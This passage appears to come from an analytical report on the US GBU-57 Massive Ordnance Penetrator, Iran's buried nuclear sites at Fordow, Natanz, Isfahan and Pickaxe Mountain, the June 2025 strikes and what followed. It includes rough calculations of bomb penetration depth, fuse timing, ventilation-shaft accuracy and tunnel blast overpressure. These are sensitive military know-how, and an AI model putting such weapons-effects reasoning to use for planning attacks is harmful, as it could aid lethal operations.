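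Other figures are much larger. ThePrint's *Why Fordow, Natanz & Isfahan facilities struck by US are critical* puts Fordow nearly half a kilometer underground. Militarnyi's *Iran Places Key Nuclear Sites 800 Meters Deep* relies on a remark by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that the most sensitive elements were "half a mile" down. But Grossi was describing Iran's nuclear program in general and did not name Fordow. Visitors might also confuse half a mile of sloping tunnel with half a mile of rock. Correct measurements can differ too, because the ground above the halls is not level. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the halls lie directly under the mountain's ridge, so the rock is thickest there.

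The disagreement hardly matters for a single MOP, which might threaten a tunnel 12 to 15 meters down in medium-strength rock, far short of either 80 or 800 meters. A Pentagon graphic from early in the program, which appears in The War Zone's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Grows More Potent*, showed a penetration depth of only 60 feet, or 18 meters. The disagreement matters more for nuclear weapons, since a 300-kiloton penetrator could threaten a hall at 90 meters but not one at 800.

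Iran may also have strengthened Fordow with special concrete. Its engineers have developed some of the world's toughest concrete because the country has frequent earthquakes. Ultra-high-performance concrete adds powdered quartz and metal or other fibers to sand and cement, and can withstand several times as much pressure as ordinary concrete. The German broadcaster DW reported that Cedric Leighton, an American military analyst, had told CNN that Iran engineered an especially hard concrete to protect the site. Leighton is an outsider, however, and the earthquakes alone would have been reason enough for the research.

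The concrete would probably help Iran less than the mountain does. In Young's equation, the penetrability of rock falls with the 0.3 power of its strength. If the same is true of concrete, a fivefold increase in strength would shorten the MOP's path through it from about 5 meters to 3. That difference is small compared with 80 meters of rock, but stronger concrete could be valuable over an entrance or a ventilation shaft, where little or no rock protects the opening.

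### The officer in the vault

On 26 June 2025, four days after the American strike, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters how the planning had begun (transcript in DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members*, 2025). In a vault in 2009, a DTRA officer saw photographs and secret intelligence of a large construction project in Iran's mountains. He and a colleague then studied the site, Fordow, for more than 15 years.

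They examined its geology, the earth the Iranians removed, the origin of the building materials, the ventilation and exhaust shafts, the electrical systems, and the equipment going in and out. Caine said they realized while doing this work that no American weapon was good enough to destroy it, and they worked with industry to develop the GBU-57. Hundreds of test shots and many drops of full-sized bombs followed. Early in the program, he said, so many specialists were running simulations that they were secretly the country's biggest users of supercomputer time.

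The account fits what is known about the intelligence. Albright and colleagues report that the United States, Britain, France and Israel had known about the site for years but could not agree on what it was for. One of them became more suspicious after seeing work there in late 2007. In early 2009, information about the equipment going in gave all four high confidence that it was a centrifuge plant. The American, French and British leaders revealed the site that September, and the IAEA first inspected it on 26 and 27 October (IAEA 2009).

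But the two officers cannot have started the bomb program, because by 2009 the bomb had already been detonated in a tunnel test and flown. *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025), an official Pentagon news story, repeats the mistake by dating the weapon's design to about 15 years before the strike. More plausibly, the officers helped turn an experimental bomb into a usable weapon and worked out how to use it against one mountain. Caine was speaking at a press conference where the defense secretary attacked reporters for their coverage of the strike, so he had reason to emphasize 15 years of preparation for this target.

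The program sped up around the time of the briefing. In 2009 Boeing won the contracts to finish fitting the bomb to the aircraft that would carry it. In February 2010 the Air Force took over the program from DTRA and made the MOP a "quick reaction" program, a procedure for fielding urgently needed weapons. The bomb first became operational in 2011, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delivers first batch of 30,000-pound bombs to Air Force* reported the delivery that November. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Lieutenant General Phillip Breedlove, then the Air Force's operations chief, calling the MOP a "good first step" and asking for a successor about a third of its size.

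### Redesign and test drops

The bomb entered service unfinished. In early 2012 Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, admitted that it needed an upgrade to be effective against Iran's deepest bunkers. In April the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, DOT&E, judged it effective against "selected" buried targets. Engineers redesigned a critical part, which the office did not identify, and tested it twice on a rocket sled. Between June and October, a B-2 dropped five bombs at White Sands, three live and two inert. DOT&E then judged the redesign adequate for the whole "currently defined target set."

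The Air Force continued with a series of upgrades called Enhanced Threat Response. DOT&E reported that two live drops in 2013 tested the bomb while its satellite guidance was being jammed. The two drops took four flights because a badly soldered wire prevented one release and a recessed connector pin prevented another. DOT&E recorded another drop in October 2014 and two more in 2015. The 2015 drops used a live bomb against a realistic target and an inert one against a concrete slab.

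The last test series began with a live drop in December 2016. A second drop, in January 2017, partly failed. DOT&E attributed the failure to a fault that seemed to appear only in specific circumstances and with improper tactics, and asked the Air Force to find the root cause. In May 2017, three B-2s each dropped one bomb on the same target. This test was closer to what an attack on Fordow would require, but DOT&E did not say whether the bombs were meant to enter the same hole one after another.

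### A fuse that can find the room

A conventional delay fuse starts counting when the bomb hits the ground. Caine said that planners set the delay separately for each MOP, and that a longer delay lets the bomb go deeper before it explodes. To choose the delay, they have to know how deep the room is and how quickly the ground will slow the bomb.

Small mistakes about a room's depth matter because the bomb crosses the room very quickly. Suppose a MOP hits silty clay at 300 meters per second above a room four meters high, with its ceiling 15 meters down. Ignoring any concrete in the roof, the bomb enters the room after about 55 milliseconds and reaches the floor after about 71, so a planner might set the delay to 63 milliseconds. But if the ceiling is really 20 meters down, the bomb explodes three meters above it, and if the ceiling is only 10 meters down, the bomb passes through the room and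 explodes three meters under the floor. Either explosion might still wreck the room, but much of the blast would go into the ground instead of along the corridors.

A fuse that senses its surroundings can correct for this. Clay slows a MOP at an average of about 100 g, but in an empty room the deceleration drops to almost nothing. A sensor can detect that drop however deep the room is. It can also count layers, so that the bomb passes through upper floors and explodes on a lower one. The War Zone describes "void-sensing" fuses of this kind for smaller American bombs, sometimes with an added delay, but says the exact abilities of the MOP's new fuse are unknown. Such a fuse does not make a bomb penetrate deeper, so it is useful only against rooms the bomb can reach.

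The Air Force began developing the Large Penetrator Smart Fuse in August 2018, a month after the Pentagon confirmed an "urgent operational need" for it. According to DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Modification*, its purpose is to threaten additional buried targets about which there is limited intelligence. In December 2020 a B-2 dropped a live bomb with the first version of the fuse on a simple tunnel. Three more live drops followed in August 2021, November 2021 and May 2022. DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification* records the last two.

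The program then ran late because realistic underground targets are slow and expensive to build. Construction went over budget, the pandemic caused shortages of labor and supplies, and the project lost its priority at the test range. The Air Force withdrew money from the full-scale tests. DOT&E recorded no significant testing of the fuse in fiscal 2023. It reported that two full-scale tests in fiscal 2024 were mainly meant to check a repair to the connection between the bomb and the B-2, and that only the second used the smart fuse. Budget cuts had also reduced the program's small-scale tests by about half.

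So the bombs that hit Fordow probably did not have the smart fuse. Scientific American described a layer-counting fuse as part of the MOP in June 2025, but DOT&E identifies the bomb in service as the version it assessed in 2017. DOT&E was also still recommending tests for the smart fuse's "eventual fielding." Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze* dates that recommendation's release to March 2026, nine months after the strike. Caine's description of individually set delays also fits the older type of fuse.

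### Which parts of the program were reactions?

The United States originally built the bomb in response to underground construction in general, not to Fordow. The work followed the 1991 war and reports that other countries were moving facilities into mountains, and the bomb's builders said they wanted it for hard and deeply buried targets. Someone may have listed Fordow as a target before 2009, since the allies had already noticed the site, but by Caine's account, DTRA's officer first learned of it that year.

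The rush to put the bomb into service is the part of its history most likely to have been a reaction to Fordow. It came after the intelligence of early 2009, and Caine gave Fordow as the reason, though in a public statement 16 years later. It is harder to say whether the rush would have happened anyway. The Air Force claimed a "long-standing requirement" for such a weapon and was checking in 2007 whether it would fit in the B-2. But the 2007 program was only for a demonstration, and the earlier 20,000-pound concept was never funded. Without Fordow, the Air Force would probably have bought the MOP later, or perhaps not at all.

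Iran was also a major reason for the upgrades from 2012 to 2017, as Panetta's remark shows, but they continued after the threat had eased. Under the nuclear agreement of July 2015, Iran promised not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. The Air Force still dropped five of the bombs in tests between December 2016 and May 2017. It may have been preparing for the agreement to fail or expire, or thinking of other countries' bunkers.

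The United States sought the smart fuse more in response to secrecy than to depth, and Fordow was probably not the main reason for it. International inspectors had been inside the plant since 2009, and Israel obtained its tunnel plans in early 2018, months before the Pentagon confirmed the need for the fuse. A bomb that can detect when it has reached a room is more useful against sites that nobody has inspected. The reaction was also slow, and Wohlstetter's phrase "muffled, lagged and very complex" describes it well. Testing of this "urgent" upgrade was still incomplete more than seven years after the Pentagon confirmed the need.

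Iran did not start digging at Fordow in response to the MOP. Work was scheduled to begin in September 2001, according to the seized documents, before the first report of Big BLU, and Iran cited the threat of military attack without naming a particular bomb. Its planners could have foreseen larger penetrators after the GBU-28, though, so they may have allowed for something like the MOP. Scientific American says Iran decided to bury its program because Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but only the raid in Iraq came early enough to explain the first tunnels.

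## What did the June 2025 strikes on Fordow and Natanz achieve?

The American strikes of 22 June 2025 almost certainly stopped uranium enrichment at Fordow and Natanz, but Iran probably kept most of the uranium it had already enriched. The strikes also did not solve the problem of bombing through deep rock, because at Fordow the bombers aimed at the plant's ventilation shafts, where the MOPs had little rock to get through.

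### Fourteen bombs on two plants

In the U.S. attack, Operation Midnight Hammer, seven B-2s flew east from Missouri for about 18 hours while other bombers flew west over the Pacific as decoys. In Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), a transcript of that morning's Pentagon press conference, General Caine says the lead B-2 dropped the first two MOPs on Fordow at 2:10 a.m. Iranian time. By his account, American weapons hit Fordow, the enrichment plant at Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan over the next 25 minutes. A submarine had fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, timed to arrive last so that they would not give the bombers away. The operation used more than 125 American aircraft and about 75 guided weapons.

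Sources disagree about how many of the 14 MOPs fell on Fordow, but the best evidence points to 12. In his second briefing, on 26 June, Caine said that the bombers attacked through two ventilation routes, with "six on each side" (transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, 2025). This fits the number of aircraft, since each B-2 carries two MOPs and Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* reports that six bombers went to Fordow and a seventh dropped its two bombs on Natanz.

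The B-2s almost certainly dropped 12 MOPs on Fordow and two on Natanz, though published counts differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran* lists six bombs for Fordow and two for Natanz, although the same paragraph gives a total of 14. The magazine may have confused bombs with bombers, or counted only one of the two ventilation routes. Two copies of the Pentagon's own news story, by Lopez, also disagree. The Army's copy gives 12 for Fordow, while the Air Force's gives 14, which is the total for both plants.

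### Down the ventilation shafts

Fordow's halls were far too deep for a MOP to reach through the mountain, so the planners used openings Iran had already dug. Caine described a main exhaust shaft with smaller ventilation shafts beside it. The graphic he showed reporters seems to have included an image from June 2008, when Iran was still building the plant and the openings were visible from above.

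In the days before the attack, Iran covered the ventilation shafts with concrete. This was very probably a reaction in the strict sense, because it apparently came after Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and it is hard to see why else Iran would seal them. There is weaker evidence of Iran's stated reasons, since the claim that the covers were meant to prevent an attack comes from Caine.

The Americans then had to change their plan because of the concrete. Some of the bomber crews described this under pseudonyms in interviews for *B-2 Pilots Tell the Story of Operation Midnight Hammer* (Gordon and Naegele, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's long Arabic summary of the interviews, *«يا للهول... إنها طهران!»*, reports that the original plan relied on open shafts. With the covers in place, the first bomber had to break the concrete before the others could attack what was underneath. Planners settled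 the final version only 16 hours before takeoff, then changed it again while the pilots slept.

In the new sequence Caine described, six bombs were assigned to each of the two ventilation routes. The first knocked off the cover, and the next four were supposed to fall down the main shaft and explode inside the plant. The sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. The second bomber also had to be ready to take over breaking the concrete if the first one failed. One of its pilots said the margin for error in timing was 15 seconds, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

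Iran's few days of concrete work made the United States use two very scarce bombs and hurriedly change its plan, but it did not stop the attack. Caine would not reveal how thick the covers were. By Young's equation, a MOP penetrates about 5 meters of ordinary concrete before it explodes. Forecast International says a test warhead penetrated 5.9 meters of a reinforced concrete block. Iran's covers were also fresh, and concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength.

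Getting a bomb down a shaft takes much more accuracy than hitting a building. The width of Fordow's shafts is not public, but suppose one is 3 meters across. A MOP is 0.8 meters wide, so its center has to come down within 1.1 meters of the center of the shaft. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped scatter, the chance of this is

1 − 2^(−(r/c)²)

where r is the largest miss that still works, here 1.1 meters, and c is the typical miss, the distance within which half the bombs fall. Forecast International gives a typical miss of less than 16 feet, or 4.9 meters. If it were as large as 4.9 meters, each bomb would have less than a 4 percent chance of going in cleanly, and four bombs would have only a 13 percent chance of getting at least one in. If it were one meter, these chances would be 57 percent and about 97 percent.

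So if the bombs went down the shafts, they were probably much more accurate than the published limit, or the shafts were much wider than 3 meters. The calculation also assumes that each bomb misses independently, but if the target coordinates were slightly wrong, all four might miss together.

Caine said the bombs traveled down the shaft at more than 1,000 feet (305 meters) per second. At that speed, a bomb could fall 85 meters, roughly the depth of the halls, down a straight, open shaft in less than 0.3 seconds.

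### Blast in a closed space

Caine said the damage came mainly from blast and overpressure "ripping through the open tunnels and destroying critical hardware." Underground, the walls confine an explosion and guide it along the tunnels, so it weakens more slowly than it would in the open, where it spreads in every direction.

The 250-by-13-meter hall in the plans that Israel seized gives a rough idea of the effect. If the hall is 6 meters high, it holds about 19,500 cubic meters of air. A MOP's explosive releases around 10 billion joules. In a sealed space, the pressure rises by roughly 0.4 times the energy divided by the volume, or about two atmospheres throughout the hall. Half an atmosphere is enough to destroy most ordinary buildings. In the open, the pressure from the same explosion would fall below half an atmosphere within about 50 meters.

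The actual pressure would be lower, because air escapes through the tunnels and the walls absorb heat. But centrifuges are thin tubes that spin at very high speed, so even a much weaker blast could wreck them. A bomb that comes down a ventilation shaft may also explode on the inner side of the tunnels' blast traps.

The Pentagon's presentation made it seem more certain than it is that the bombs exploded in the halls. The video Caine played showed a test of a single bomb, and he said his description of the damage rested on extensive modeling. He also said that the weapons had hit their aim points and exploded, and that pilots in the following aircraft had seen the first explosions. The ten-story fireball that Gordon and Naegele describe is good evidence that the first bombs exploded, but those bombs were aimed at the concrete covers near the surface.

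*Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say* (10 July 2025) reported that senior officials at DTRA could not say whether the bombs had reached the buried rooms. In September, the colonel who led the bomber crews would not discuss measurable evidence that the bombs had hit their targets, according to Fox News' *Inside Operation Midnight Hammer*. Such evidence may well exist, but it remains classified.

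### Natanz and Isfahan

Natanz was an easier target for bunker-busting bombs than Fordow. Iran built the underground halls at Natanz by cut-and-cover, so they are much shallower than Fordow's and lie under earth and concrete instead of a mountain. A MOP goes several times as far through loose ground as through rock, so Natanz may have been the only target that night where the bombs worked mainly by penetrating the ground.

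It is hard to know how much these two bombs added to the damage Israel had already done. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CNN after the strike that the above-ground plant at Natanz was completely destroyed, according to a Bosnian report, Avaz's *Agencija za atomsku energiju*. He added that the loss of power after Israeli attacks had seriously damaged the underground halls. Centrifuges can crash when their power fails suddenly. Fordow had its own emergency power supply, so it did not suffer the same damage.

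At Isfahan, the United States hit surface buildings and tunnel entrances with cruise missiles and dropped no MOPs. Caine reportedly told senators in a classified briefing on 26 June that the bombs probably would not have been effective because the site was so deep. *US did not use bunker-buster bombs on one of Iran's nuclear sites*, a CNN report by Bertrand and Cohen, attributes this account to three people who heard him and a fourth who was briefed on his remarks. The attack did not fully destroy the buried tunnels, according to Iran International (2025).

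Depth is probably only part of the explanation, because Fordow's halls were also too deep to reach through rock. The difference may be that Fordow had shafts leading toward its halls. A plant full of running machines needs a lot of ventilation, while a tunnel for storing uranium needs very little and may have no large vertical shaft. If so, the only openings at Isfahan were the entrances, which cruise missiles could hit.

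Closing the entrances is a functional defeat, which works less well against a storage site than against a plant. A plant stops producing at once without air, power or staff, but uranium in a blocked tunnel does not spoil, and Iran can dig it out later if nobody stops it.

### Months or years?

The first American assessment, which leaked within days, was much less optimistic than the president. CBS News reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) initially thought the strikes had set the nuclear program back by only months. Ynet's *Hegseth calls 'highly successful' Iran strike one of 'most complex operations'* gives more detail. In Iran Watch's transcript of 26 June, defense secretary Pete Hegseth reads out several more favorable assessments. The table compares these assessments with later ones.

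| Who and when | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, about 23 June 2025 | Intelligence from the first 24 hours | Fordow temporarily out of use, many centrifuges largely intact, a delay of months |
| CIA, 25 June 2025 | New intelligence, including from a source with a good record | Several key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, by 26 June 2025 | Not stated | Fordow's critical infrastructure destroyed and its enrichment plant inoperable |
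| David Albright's institute, by 26 June 2025 | Mainly satellite images | Iran's centrifuge enrichment program effectively destroyed |
| IAEA, March 2026 | Satellite images, without inspections | All three known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged |

The DIA report deserves the least weight because it was the earliest. Hegseth said that it was low-confidence, that it had not been coordinated with other agencies and that, by its own account, a proper assessment would take weeks. He called it a "restrike report," which helps commanders decide whether to attack a target again and so puts speed ahead of completeness. But he acknowledged that it found severe damage likely.

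The CIA had better evidence but has not published it. Israel and Hegseth, who chose which assessments to read out, both had an obvious interest in reporting success. Hegseth also quoted Iran's foreign ministry, which admitted that its installations were "badly damaged." The admission is useful evidence because it was embarrassing, although Iran might also have wanted its enemies to think they had no reason to strike again.

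The IAEA was more cautious at first. In the interview that Avaz relays, Grossi said nobody could say how bad the underground damage at Fordow was, though changes in the terrain meant it might be considerable. He was more confident by March 2026, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026), even though Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Iran still had not let them return by June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

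Albright, a physicist who has followed Iran's program for decades, still believed in November 2026 that "the centrifuge program, as it was, no longer exists" and that what remained were "remnants" (Weiss, 2026, *B-2 pilots reveal how Israeli strikes cleared path for US attack*). In *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow. But nearly 4,000 others were idle, which made them less vulnerable to blast, and Iran may be able to salvage some.

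These later judgments also reflect more than one night's bombing. Israel had attacked Natanz and the workshops that made centrifuges, and the fighting resumed in 2026. Public evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the total damage the 14 MOPs did. They probably mattered most at Fordow, which had kept its electricity through Israel's attacks.

The estimates of months and years may also be for different tasks. Rebuilding plants on the old scale, with thousands of new centrifuges, would probably take years. Enriching enough uranium for a few bombs might take much less time, if Iran could recover its existing stock and get a small number of surviving centrifuges working.

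### What happened to the uranium?

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. This was enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to the IAEA measure that The National cites. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, the level usually called weapons-grade.

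Some of the uranium may have left Fordow before the bombs fell. The National reports that the IAEA had tracked a convoy carrying what it thought was a substantial amount away from Fordow shortly before the war. At the briefing on 26 June, a reporter asked Hegseth about satellite photographs of more than a dozen trucks at the site two days before the American attack. He replied that he wasn't aware of any intelligence that "things were not where they were supposed to be." His answer left open whether the uranium had been moved, because he did not say where it was supposed to be. The trucks might instead have been carrying concrete for the shafts.

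The largest known share was at Isfahan. Grossi put it at a bit more than 200 kilograms, almost half of the 60 percent material, which would be enough for four or five weapons by the same measure. American officials believed that Isfahan's tunnels held nearly 60 percent of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the CNN report, as relayed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The American figure may be higher because it includes uranium enriched to lower levels.

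Grossi also thought some of the material was still at Natanz, and that the attacks might have destroyed some of what Iran kept outside Isfahan. In April 2026 he said most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, as Iran International's *Majority of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely still at Isfahan site* (2026) reports. He based this on satellite images and intelligence that showed no sign of a transfer. The IAEA has not been able to check its seals, and its confidential report of June 2026 said it had no information about the stockpile.

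So the uranium's survival is also an inference, though a fairly strong one. The European Council on Foreign Relations calls the stock largely intact but trapped. It reports that American intelligence agencies are watching Isfahan and are highly confident they would notice any attempt to retrieve the uranium. That confidence applies only to uranium that is still there, and Iran may have moved some of it before or during the bombing. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) reported that Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs.

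### What the attack depended on

By the time of the American strikes, Israeli aircraft had been destroying Iranian air defenses for more than a week. Weiss reports that the pilot who led the American mission said this "made it a lot safer for us." Caine acknowledged that the Americans had used some of this "preparatory work" to choose their route. American fighters also flew ahead and fired at possible missile sites. Iran's fighters never took off. Some crews received warnings of enemy fire on the way out, but later assessments found that nobody had shot at the bombers.

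The B-2s might have gotten through on stealth alone, without Israel's help. But the United States has only about 20 of them, and the mission used more than a third of the fleet. The loss of even one would have been very serious, and the bombers had to pass over Fordow one after another on a tight schedule. If Iran's air defenses had been intact, a president might reasonably have decided against the strike. Air defenses and rock therefore each make the other harder to overcome.

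Fordow's rock forced the United States to look for a way to reach the plant without bombing through the mountain. But the plant needed ventilation shafts, and another 100 meters of straight, open shaft would have added only about a third of a second to a bomb's fall. A heavy permanent plug with air passages too narrow for a bomb would probably have protected the plant better than extra depth.

The attackers also knew exactly where to aim, thanks to years of surveillance, the inspections and the seized plans. The United States cannot count on having all of this information for a site that Iran digs later, especially if Iran hides the shafts while digging them.

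## What have Iran and the United States done since the strikes?

Since June 2025 Iran has been protecting and fitting out Pickaxe Mountain, a buried site near Natanz, and has started digging at another site. The United States has issued a contract for prototypes of a successor to the MOP, prepared a test site in granite and asked for research into a different way of breaking rock. Much of this was under way before the strikes, including most of the digging at Pickaxe Mountain and the search for a new bomb. As of 27 November 2026, the United States had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain but had not done so.

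| Date | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Announces a centrifuge plant under Pickaxe Mountain and starts digging | |
| March 2024 | | Asks industry for designs for a lighter successor to the MOP |
| April 2025 | Is building a security perimeter around the mountain | |
| June 2025 | | Bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan |
| July to December 2025 | Reinforces tunnel entrances; starts a new buried site at Behjatabad | Issues the prototype contract (September) |
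| February 2026 | Adds protection at Pickaxe Mountain | Prepares a granite test site at White Sands; goes to war on 28 February |
| April to June 2026 | Blocks two entrances at Pickaxe Mountain with soil; adds obstacles at Fordow | Asks for shock-wave research; seeks more companies for the new bomb |
| By August 2026 | Does more building at Pickaxe Mountain than in any earlier year | |

### Pickaxe Mountain before the strikes

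Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about two kilometers south of the Natanz enrichment plant. It has two tunnel complexes under it, one from 2007 and a larger one that Iran announced in 2020, after sabotage at Natanz. Iran said the new tunnels would hold a plant for assembling several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, according to the *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* from David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security. The institute's analysts thought the halls were also big enough for an enrichment plant. Iranian officials promised that the replacement would be larger, more advanced and better protected than the sabotaged site, DW reports.

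The digging meets the first two tests for a reaction to sabotage, because it came afterward and Iran gave the damage as its reason. But guards and fences would be a much cheaper defense against saboteurs than tunneling into a mountain. Iran probably chose the depth because it also expected air attacks, and by 2020 the MOP had been in service for nine years.

Most reports describe the mountain's rock as granite. Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran’s nuclear centrifuges from bombing* (2026) describes the mountain as part of a volcanic arc that formed tens of millions of years ago, and its rock as tough to penetrate. Even if the rock were highly fractured, a MOP would penetrate only about 6 meters.

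The usual estimate of the tunnels' depth is 80 to 100 meters. Experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gave the Associated Press that figure in 2023, based on the size of the piles of excavated dirt and other satellite data. UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain* calls this the first published estimate and adds that Albright's institute thought the tunnels might be deeper still. But DW attributes the same range to Albright's institute, so many of the articles that repeat the figure may depend on one analysis.

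Dirt piles show how much rock has come out, but not how deep the halls are. The analysts presumably compared the height of the entrances with the height of the ridge above them. In that case, the halls would be deeper than estimated if the tunnels slope downward, and shallower if the tunnels end before they are under the ridge.

The site is further out of the MOP's reach than comparisons usually suggest. Outlook India's *Trump's Pickaxe Mountain Threat*, for example, compares the depth of 80 to 100 meters with an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the MOP can get through about 60 meters of ground "under suitable conditions." Suitable conditions mean soft soil. In medium-strength rock, a MOP might threaten a tunnel 12 to 15 meters down, so the halls would be safe from it even at half their estimated depth.

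A nuclear penetrator could threaten them, but in an October 2026 interview President Trump ruled out using nuclear weapons against the site, saying "We don't have to."

The newer complex has four entrances, two on the east side of the mountain and two on the west, each 6 meters wide and 8 meters tall. To close it, an attacker would have to block all four and keep them blocked.

In April 2025, two months before the strikes, Iran was building a security perimeter around the mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex* interpreted this as a sign that Iran was increasingly worried about people getting into the tunnels undetected. A perimeter wall would not protect the tunnels from bombs, so it is more consistent with the threat of sabotage that prompted the project.

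### A lighter successor to the MOP

The American search for a new bomb also began before the strikes. In March 2024 the Air Force asked companies for ideas on a warhead weighing no more than 22,000 pounds that could defeat "Hard and Deeply Buried Targets." The project became the Next Generation Penetrator (NGP).

The limit probably has more to do with the aircraft than with Iran. The new B-21 bomber is about two-thirds the size of the B-2, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says it is unclear whether a MOP would fit inside. The Air Force had also wanted something smaller since the MOP entered service. Pickaxe Mountain may have added to the case, since its tunnels had been publicly known for years.

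A lighter bomb normally goes less deep. If the NGP weighed 22,000 pounds (about 10 tonnes) and was as wide as the MOP, Young's equation predicts that it would go about 14 percent less deep into the same rock at the same speed. To go twice as deep as the MOP at that weight, it would have to be only 44 centimeters wide. Even a solid steel rod of that width and weight, with no explosive in it, would be more than 8 meters long, compared with a little over 6 meters for the MOP. A denser metal such as tungsten would shorten the rod but would still take up the space the explosive needs.

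A faster bomb could go deeper if it survived the impact. But even an NGP that was 44 centimeters wide and hit at 600 meters per second, twice the speed assumed for the MOP, would penetrate only about 19 meters of medium-strength rock. That is less than a quarter of the way to the halls under Pickaxe Mountain.

JNS's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress expands* (2026) says the NGP is meant to reach deeper targets than the MOP. It may do so in soil or weak rock. In granite, its more likely advantages are that more kinds of aircraft could carry it and that it could hit a shaft or entrance more accurately. The Air Force describes it more modestly as "a similar MOP-like capability" with "superior technology."

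### Concrete at the entrances

After the strikes, Iran rushed to strengthen the entrances of the older, 2007 tunnels by adding concrete slabs over them and over alcoves it had recently built there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. The institute suspected that Iran might have moved uranium or equipment inside before the American attack. A satellite image from 18 June 2025 shows a truck leaving the area, but a single truck is weak evidence of such a move.

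Iran continued the same kind of work at the newer complex after the strikes. Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site* summarizes a Washington Post review of satellite images, which found that since 22 June Iran had nearly completed a security perimeter, reinforced a tunnel entrance and excavated more material. The Week's *Revealed* (2025) reports that CSIS also saw construction intensify between 30 June and 30 September. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that by December two entrances had extra protection and tunneling seemed to be continuing.

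The concrete slabs are the clearest reaction to the strikes. Iran's leaders had learned from the attacks on Isfahan's entrances and Fordow's shafts that the openings were the weak points. A slab a few meters thick might protect an entrance from a smaller weapon, though it would not stop a MOP. The United States would then have to use scarce MOPs on entrances or leave them open.

Iran has not confirmed this explanation. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 26 September 2025 that satellite images could not show what was happening at the site and called for international inspectors to look, but Iran then did not let them in. Ali Larijani, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, confirmed only that Iran was still using the site. CSIS offered three possible explanations for the work that autumn, the first being that Iran was simply pushing to finish the centrifuge plant it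 had always planned.

The United States issued the prototype contract for the NGP in the same month as Pezeshkian's remarks. The competition had already been running for 18 months, so the contract is not good evidence of a reaction to the strikes or to what Iran built after them. The Air Force did have to buy more MOPs to replace those it had dropped, and it plans for this batch to be the last before it moves on to the NGP.

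### Both sides prepare for war

In early 2026 Iran rushed to protect Pickaxe Mountain against air attack. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had used the time since protests broke out on 28 December, as an expected American or Israeli attack did not come. Satellite images from mid-February showed piles of construction material near the entrances, according to WHMI's *Iran’s hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*.

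In the same weeks, American engineers were digging at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. JNS relays the details, which CNN pieced together from contracting records and satellite images. Excavation began between 16 and 18 February. A construction company submitted its estimate on 17 February and received the contract the next day. On 24 February, four days before the war, a manager at DTRA signed the justification for the $1.2 million emergency contract. The company had two to three weeks to repair an underground facility for a live-fire test of "classified capabilities against rapidly emerging threats."

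The test site is in granite, as is Pickaxe Mountain. Three sources told CNN that the planned test was connected with the war and was meant to find a way to attack Iran's deepest sites. Testing in similar rock makes sense because penetration depends so much on the ground. Trevithick (2026) points out in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* that the New Mexico range was also used to prepare for the 2025 attack.

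This is fairly strong evidence of a reaction. The contract justification was an internal request for money, not a press release, and routine maintenance is a poor explanation for the hurry. But the passages CNN quoted don't name Iran, so the link depends on anonymous sources. The excavation continued until mid-March, so the test, if it took place at all, probably came too late to help plan the opening attacks.

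Iran was protecting entrances against an attack it expected, and the United States was preparing to attack sites it had watched for years, so neither needed to see the other's latest move before acting. Richardson's equations, in which both sides adjust continuously, fit this better than a model in which they take turns.

### The war that began in February 2026

It is uncertain whether the United States dropped any MOPs in the new war, which it called Operation Epic Fury. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to reinvent the bunker-buster bomb* (2026) said in late May that the Air Force had used the bomb "in the campaign against Iran," which could refer to the new war or only to June 2025. Ynet (2026) reported in September that American forces had concentrated on types of targets other than those deep underground, which suggests they may not have dropped any in the new war.

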